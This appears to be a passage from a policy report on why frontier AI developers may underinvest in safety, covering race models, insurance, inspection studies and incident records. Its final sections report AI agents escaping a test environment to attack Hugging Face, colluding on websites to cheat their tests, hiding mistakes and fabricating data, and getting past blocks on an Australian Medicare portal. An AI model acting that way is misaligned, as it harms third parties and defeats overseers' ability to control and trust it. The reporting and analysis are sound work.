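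In general, suppose a safeguard costs c and lowers the probability of disaster by d, the disaster would do harm L, and the company is worth W. Society should want the safeguard if c < d × L, but the owners profit from it only if c < d × W. In the example, a developer that cared only about profit would skip any equally effective safeguard that cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

The range shrinks as the company grows. A developer worth more than $500 billion would buy this safeguard. But no company is worth as much as the harm from mass deaths or economic collapse, so for catastrophic risk some gap remains at any size. The calculation also overstates the developer's incentive, because it assumes that the disaster would certainly ruin the company. If investigators could not trace an epidemic to a model, the company that trained the model might lose nothing.

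Safety research has external benefits too. A developer that publishes a better way to detect deception in a model helps its rivals for free. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers and the high initial cost of safety research among the reasons to expect too little of it.

Developers still have some reason to spend on safety, since their executives and staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted biological safeguards that no American law required. The argument implies only that developers will stop spending while another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of harm.

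### Damages larger than the company

Liability law is supposed to correct this by making a company pay for the harm it causes. If a court could collect $1 trillion from the developer in the example, its owners would count the full $1 billion benefit and buy the safeguard. But a company worth $100 billion can pay at most $100 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, since damages beyond its assets cost it nothing. Liability would not change the decision here, because the calculation already assumed that the owners would lose everything.

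Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, its owners also have no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A $10 trillion catastrophe costs them the same as a $100 billion one. They would gain nothing from a safeguard that only limited the damage, such as a faster way to cut off a misused model, if the first hour would ruin the company anyway. Larger fines have the same limit, because the owners can lose no more than their stake in the company. They have even less to lose if they expect the government to rescue a company that has become too important to fail.

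### What compulsory insurance could add

Suppose the law required the developer to carry $1 trillion of insurance, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims. The premium would be $10 billion without the safeguard and $9 billion with it. The developer would save $1 billion in premiums by spending $500 million on the safeguard, so it would install it out of self-interest.

No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, but smaller policies still strengthen the incentive to buy the safeguard, in proportion to their cover. With $200 billion of cover, the safeguard would lower the premium by $200 million. The owners gain $100 million anyway, so the total benefit would be $300 million, which is still less than the safeguard's price. In this example the cover would have to reach $400 billion before the safeguard paid for itself, so realistic insurance would do more to encourage safeguards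 against large accidents than against the worst catastrophes.

The premium falls only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and judge what it is worth. If the insurer can't, insurance may increase the danger, because the developer no longer bears the cost of its own carelessness. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout reviews several ways insurers can limit it. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect its operations, charge more for riskier conduct, and refuse to cover a company that ignores a safety code. They can also pay for safety research and share the results. But insurers in some industries have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and hiding information.

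Trout concludes that insurance could improve safety at frontier developers, but only under a carefully designed mandate. The required insurance would cover catastrophic risks but not routine ones. A few major developers would buy it from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, presumably because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

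A mutual insurer would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one member's disaster. It would still have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. A regulator deciding which safeguards to require would face the same difficulty, but an insurer that can survive the claim at least loses money if it underestimates the risk.

### A simple race

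The analysis so far has assumed that the developer has no competitors. A small model illustrates the effect of competition. Its numbers are not estimates of real risks.

Each of n firms puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning the race is its own x divided by the sum of everyone's. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x, and otherwise collects a prize worth 1. Losing and causing a disaster are both worth 0. If the other firms' shares add up to X, a firm's expected prize is

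x / (x + X) × (1 − x)

A higher x makes winning more likely but makes the win less likely to be worth anything. The firm does best where a small increase in x no longer changes the expected prize. When all n firms choose the same x, this condition becomes n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, so

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

That is the equilibrium, the point at which no firm gains by changing its own x. The winner then causes a disaster with probability x. The table compares the equilibrium with a rule that caps x at 0.1:

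| Firms | Disaster risk without a rule | Expected prize per firm | Expected prize per firm with x capped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Every firm is better off under the cap, because when all the firms speed up, no firm's chance of winning improves and the prize becomes less likely to survive. So a firm could sincerely ask for a common rule while racing as hard as it could until the rule took effect.

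A voluntary promise would not hold in this model. Suppose two firms agree to x = 0.1 and one secretly breaks the agreement. The firm that breaks it does best by choosing about 0.23, which raises its expected prize from 0.45 to 0.54 and lowers the honest firm's to 0.27. Each firm has this temptation and knows that the other does too. OpenAI decided in 2025 that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without such safeguards, which looks much like preparation for this situation.

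The cap looks so attractive partly because speed itself has no value in the model. If earlier AI would bring earlier medicines, slowing down would delay them, and these numbers don't include that loss.

### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a richer model that later work on AI races often cites. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

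Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for two teams to zero and for five to 60%.

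More information increased the danger. In the two-team case with μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rose from 50% to 67% when the teams knew their own skill, and stayed at 67% when they also knew each other's. A team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams does not always increase the danger. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones skimp on safety and the strong ones take more care. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. A high μ means that skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. Nobody knows whether frontier AI is like that, so we cannot tell from the model whether a new competitor in 2023 made the world more or less safe.

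### When a bigger disaster does not slow the race

One might expect rivals to stop if the danger were great enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players, with the United States and China as the main example, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first player takes a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a disaster D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

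first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

When π is 90%, I is $90 billion and D is $10 trillion, each player wants to deploy first once the prize exceeds $100 billion, but the gamble has a positive expected value for that player only above about $1.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If D doubles, the lower figure stays at $100 billion and the upper one rises to about $2.3 trillion.

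Fear of disaster can even make a player hurry. Suppose a player thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 88%. Going first then lowers its expected loss by 2% of D, or $200 billion. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if there were no prize. If both players think their own AI is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

Tan's main liability remedy is a deposit that a developer makes before release and forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. This avoids the problem that nobody may be left to sue or to pay after a catastrophe. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D for the developer's interests to match those of both players together, admits that this is impossible, and argues that smaller deposits would still help. But in Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be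 unsafe. If it loses the deposit for any uncertified release, as Tan describes, 2(1 − π)D is enough. In the example, that lowers the deposit from $20 trillion to $2 trillion, which is still far too much for any company.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

Tan's result depends on comparing going first with going second. If the prize in the same example is $500 billion, going first is worth −$640 billion and going second −$1 trillion, so going first is better. But if neither player deploys, both get zero, so a player who was sure that the other would wait would also wait. Racing and waiting can then both be stable, and the players' problem is whether they can trust each other to wait.

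In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. They found that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries may still end up racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

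Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side has to assume that the other is accelerating. They seem to disagree mainly about what each side can verify. Given OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, Tan's assumption was fairly realistic in 2023, but better monitoring could make it false.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can watch each other and respond, which the simpler models leave out. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. At low risk, the only equilibrium is for the firms to race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety knowledge, and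 at high risk, keeping to that pace is the only equilibrium.

"High" here means high for the firms. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, and suppose that the chance of disaster per year is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together only if

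yearly chance of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both race

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, slowing development to match safety lowers growth by 5 percentage points. The firms would both want to slow down only if racing carried at least a 5% chance of disaster every year. The model counts only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Anyone who also counted the deaths would want restraint at a far lower risk, but the firms would keep racing until the risk reached 5%. The external-cost problem therefore arises even when two rational companies can each see everything the other does.

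Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals makes restraint harder, because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond. Companies constantly revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react is more realistic. Their result supports rules that make companies disclose what they have built internally, at least if the disclosures reach competitors as well as officials.

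### The number of firms and their resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026, an account from the policy school where two of the authors work). This is close to Tan's cancellation, but here it depends on how many firms are racing.

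The most surprising finding is that limiting firms' resources can raise the risk of disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, more resources can lower the risk because each firm can do more safety work while still racing for speed.

This finding is a serious objection to the idea that a government could make AI safer just by restricting chips or training compute, especially as few companies could build a frontier model in 2023. It is a weaker objection to a pause, because it concerns the chance that AGI goes wrong when it arrives, and having fewer resources also delays its arrival. A delay would give regulators and outside researchers more time, a benefit that a model in which only the firms produce safety would leave out. The finding also gives no reason to oppose a rule that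 requires safety work directly.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues thought that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public AI project could each help in some circumstances. Having fewer firms could also do harm, for example by raising prices. Bueno de Mesquita also observed that companies may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain why Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency while OpenAI kept racing, but a wish to keep competitors out would explain it too.

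### How large is the prize?

All these races become less dangerous if losing is less costly. In the simple model with two firms, suppose that the winner shares a fraction S of the prize with the loser whenever there is no disaster. The equilibrium becomes

x = (1 − 2S) / (3 − 4S)

The risk is 33% if the loser gets nothing, 25% if it gets a quarter of the prize, and 14% if it gets 40%. If the firms split the prize equally, they have no reason to race. Tan proposes a similar policy, a windfall clause under which the winner gives part of the profits to the others.

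Competition so far has looked more like a race with a shared prize, in which a company could finish a few months late and still have a business. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years, and Google and Anthropic had models comparable to GPT-4 about a year after its release.

Tan expects AGI to be different because it could improve itself and turn a short lead into a permanent one. Past races between chatbots are poor evidence about whether that would happen. Also, companies in these models respond to the prize they expect, whatever it turns out to be, so executives who believe that the winner takes everything may cut corners even if they are wrong.

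### Does safety have to slow a company down?

Some safety work pays for itself, because an AI model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The usual assumption in race models, that effort spent on safety is effort taken from speed, is therefore only partly true.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a developer can do more safety research without delaying any new capability if it takes the computing power from serving customers. Gan starts with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what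 they would have received during the period.

These percentages depend on untested assumptions about how well safety research works. Gan also models a single developer under a regulator. A developer with rivals could still lose customers and revenue if the extra safety work made its service worse. But the finding weakens the claim that safety rules inevitably let a foreign competitor catch up technically, because a rule could require more safety research without changing the pace of capability research.

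### Would reputation be enough?

A developer also has a reputation to protect, and customers can leave faster than courts can act. Reputation encourages safety most when a product harms the people who buy it. If a chatbot regularly gives a law firm false citations, the firm notices and switches. Trout argues that markets and liability reinforce each other in such cases, but that markets help much less when the victims are outside the transaction. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is no worse at writing emails, so most of its customers have no selfish reason to leave. They would learn which developer was careless only after a catastrophe, when leaving could no longer prevent it.

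A major accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant did for nuclear power. This gives developers a common interest in safety, but each bears only part of the loss. If five equal companies would each lose $20 billion in business after one company's accident, the careless one considers its own loss but not the $80 billion the others would lose. Careful developers therefore have a financial reason to want rules that bind their least careful rival.

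## Controlled studies of oversight in other industries

Economic models can explain why a developer might spend too little on safety, but they can't show that an inspector would make it spend more. Nobody has run an experiment on regulating frontier AI, so the best causal evidence on whether outside oversight reduces harm comes from factories and other ordinary workplaces.

### Random safety inspections

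Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is usually misleading. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the places they visit look unusually dangerous. Injuries also tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects, which makes inspections look more effective than they are.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms from the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms record injuries more fully, which makes it seem that the inspection caused injuries.

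Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Converted from the paper's logarithms, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries is about 2% to 16%, so the true effect could be small.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4% of the inspected firms had failed by 2006, against 5.6% of the others. Employment, payroll and sales all grew slightly faster at the inspected firms, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The interval for sales ran from −8.4% to +8.8%, so a loss of several percent cannot be ruled out.

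Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that one inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. If that is roughly right, the firms had probably been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. Companies may therefore underspend on safety even when they bear much of the cost of an accident.

The study was close to a randomised trial, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery and lost, so they had to build the comparison group by matching. The Department of Labor noted this in its review and rated the causal evidence "moderate".

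The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the lottery results. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). There was again no significant effect on business outcomes. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited 24% of those not chosen, which would make any effect harder to detect.

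Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that an inspection in this programme led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, or 9%. The longer period and an adjustment for late visits to the comparison group probably explain part of the increase in the estimate. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

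All these figures measure the effect of one more inspection. The comparison firms had to obey the same safety rules and knew that an inspector might come, so the effect of having rules and inspectors at all could be larger. That effect is the relevant one for frontier AI in 2023, because no American or British agency had the job of inspecting developers' safety work.

### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

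Governments often leave the checking to private auditors hired by the companies being checked, as the White House accord of 2026 does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

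The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. Four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

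The readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, show what the auditors had been doing. The table gives the share of readings that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, while the independent engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better incentives had evidently made the same auditors more honest.

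The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this drop, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is barely statistically significant.

Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attributed this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits apparently reduced pollution where a severe penalty was likely.

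Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. A central fund without repeat measurements might achieve little, since a plant could still pay its auditor on the side.

A large audit firm has more reputation to lose than a small one in Gujarat, so it might be more honest. Duflo and colleagues accepted that auditors have better incentives when a market has few of them, but thought recent American experience showed that those incentives were not enough without regulatory oversight.

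### An industry code without outside checks

The American chemical industry tried to do without outside checks. In 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and public trust had collapsed, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme whose codes every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

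In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants have to report by law. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join, possibly because membership made poor performers harder to tell from good ones. Members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That second test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it is weak evidence either way.

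After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half during the study, so anyone who looked only at the members' progress might well have called the programme a success.

This was an observational study, and companies chose whether to join. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also could not tell how members would have behaved without the programme. The programme may have helped indirectly, by turning public attention to the companies outside it.

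*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King wrote that effective programmes usually rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

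The safety frameworks of 2023 also relied on self-assessment, but their conditions for holding back a model were more specific than anything in Responsible Care.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation has a much better reputation in nuclear power. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country has belonged to it since. Every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other operators spends five or six weeks at each site, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The team grades the plant against standards that often go beyond the law, and the company has to correct any problems it finds.

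INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) reported that a typical reactor shut down automatically six times a year in the early 1980s, but that by 2007 most had no such shutdowns. It also reported that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the nuclear industry's transformation, found self-regulation surprisingly successful.

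These are before-and-after comparisons, with no control group of reactors outside INPO. Operators gained experience over the same years, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also regulating them, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

INPO also had substantial enforcement power behind it. A reactor cannot run without the government's permission. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox noted that it had twice shown its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The operators' mutual insurer can also read the reports, and a company suspended from INPO would have trouble getting insurance, though by 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend one.

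The commission was not always strict. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused it of favouring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety problems open for nearly 20 years. If that criticism was fair, INPO may have achieved a lot by itself, or the mere possibility of a shutdown may have been enough.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. Its *Safety is not proprietary* said the industry's own commitment to safety mattered most, but also called for more effective government oversight. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* listed obstacles to copying INPO, including the oil industry's many companies, varied technology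 and trade secrets.

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, but they compete much harder than regulated utilities did and keep more secrets from one another. The Frontier Model Forum could have copied INPO's inspections in 2023, but it had no regulator or insurer to turn to if a member ignored the results.

### Rare harm and immature tests

Workplace injuries and polluted water are common enough to count. A catastrophe is not, and this makes a similar experiment on AI practically impossible. Let p be a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe without a rule, and q the chance with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half of the experiment needs about

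n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

years of observation, added up over all its developers. If the rule halves the risk from 1% to 0.5%, n is about 4,700. With five developers in each half, the experiment would take more than 900 years.

King and Lenox faced the same difficulty in the chemical industry, and studied routine emissions partly because accidents are too rare to show much about a company's performance. So none of these studies tested whether oversight prevents disasters, even in factories. Fewer everyday injuries would be weak evidence that it does, since a plant with few falls and burns can still have a tank that is about to explode.

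The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations tracked warning signs of reactor accidents, such as automatic shutdowns. A possible equivalent for AI is counting how often models break into computer systems during testing. But engineers understand how a reactor fails and can say which faults bring it closer to a meltdown. Nobody has a comparable account of how a misbehaving model would lead to a catastrophe, so a fall in incidents would be encouraging but hard to interpret.

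Inspectors in the factory studies also knew what to look for. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same outlet with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Two teams testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might disagree because one had better access or wrote better prompts. A low score could mean that the model was harmless or that the testers were not good enough. This makes it hard to pay auditors a bonus for accuracy, which requires a true value to compare their results with.

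The immaturity of the tests weakens the case for outside inspection less than it may seem to, because a developer's own staff rely on the same tests. Those staff know their model better, but an inspectorate can borrow staff from developers. INPO drew about a third of its technical staff from US nuclear power companies and their foreign counterparts.

Auditors can also check many things without knowing how dangerous a model is. They can find out whether a developer ran the tests it reported, who has access to the model weights, and whether the developer disclosed its incidents. They can repeat a random sample of the developer's tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The evidence on auditors probably transfers to AI better than the other evidence, because the temptation to please a paying client hardly depends on the type of hazard.

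The effect sizes in these studies are a poor guide to frontier AI. The smallest reduction in the injury studies was 3%. If an inspection regime reduced the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by that proportion, from 1% to 0.97%, the expected benefit would be $3 billion. But no study gives a reason to expect a 3% reduction rather than zero or 30%.

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law required plants to publish their emissions, and they observed that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI was one of those industries in 2023, because developers had no duty to publish comparable safety measurements. As a result, researchers have no good baseline for judging whether later rules made the models safer.

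## Case records: releases, incidents and government interventions

Individual releases, accidents and government interventions provide the most direct evidence about frontier developers. Each case can show which constraint applied, what effect it had, and whether a stronger rule would probably have changed the outcome.

### Bing and the test in India

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. Within days it was insulting and threatening some of them. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. On February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, because the strangest answers tended to come late in long conversations. The company confirmed in March that Bing had been running on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released when the chatbot launched.

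No law required Microsoft to test the chatbot before launching it. Concern for its reputation led Microsoft to limit the chatbot ten days later. Sceptics of regulation can fairly cite this case, since the harm was mostly embarrassment and no regulator could have acted much faster. But this pressure worked because any user could see the fault and post a picture of it. Ordinary customers would not have noticed if the same model had been able to help someone make a pathogen.

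Microsoft had also had a warning from a trial of the chatbot in India in late 2022, when a user complained on the company's support forum that November about its rude behaviour. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

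The review was a private arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI, so Microsoft broke no law by skipping it. If the law had required companies to finish such a review before any public test, Microsoft would have faced a penalty for going ahead. Such a law might not have changed the launch, since the review board eventually approved the model, but it would have made the omission harder to hide. Even most of OpenAI's directors did not know about it. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one director heard about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

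### The OpenAI board crisis

Unusually, OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors in 2023. The company belonged to a nonprofit whose board owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had a share sale pending that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

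Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The directors did not cite a dangerous model or an ignored test when they dismissed him. In March 2024, a law firm's review for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board could not have judged whether those processes worked.

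Altman's dismissal is much better evidence about governance. The directors had clear legal authority, but the people and computing power that made OpenAI valuable could move to Microsoft, which had no such board. A public rule on frontier training would have applied to Microsoft too, so the staff could not have escaped it by changing employers. An inspector with a right to see the test results would also have depended less on Altman's candour than the directors did. Even with both, the directors would still have had to judge whether to dismiss him.

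### Agents on the loose in 2026

By 2026 the typical incident involved an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing websites and running programs. In July, several OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face's attackers had been contained and the FBI alerted. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had begun working with Hugging Face immediately and told the public the next day. Because the company was slow to detect the attack, a reporting deadline would have done little here, though a duty to monitor agents during tests might have done more.

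OpenAI published the findings of its investigation in August, alongside reports by two independent firms, but it still had not disclosed everything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Outside experts had already asked whether the models had crossed the limits in the company's own safety policy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*), which only OpenAI was entitled to decide.

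OpenAI did not, however, disclose another incident until the press had reported it. Its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. Fortune (2026) reported an allegation that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. With the help of six independent investigators, Reuters then found ten more websites that the agents had used to communicate. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compared the effect on these sites to spam rather than hacking.

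OpenAI said it had long treated misalignment, meaning models acting against human intentions, as a research question for technical documents. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach because another company was a victim. On September 16 it published six more cases, including attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data, and promised to disclose such incidents systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* also quoted OpenAI's warning that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer".

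### The Medicare portal and the police tip

The drawbacks of delay are clearest in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on a Medicare statistics portal. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10. That was 84 days after the breach.

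Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the direct effects as minor. The government caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cited officials' emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra. For the first 12 weeks, though, the people responsible for the portal could not check what the agent had changed, because they did not know it had been there.

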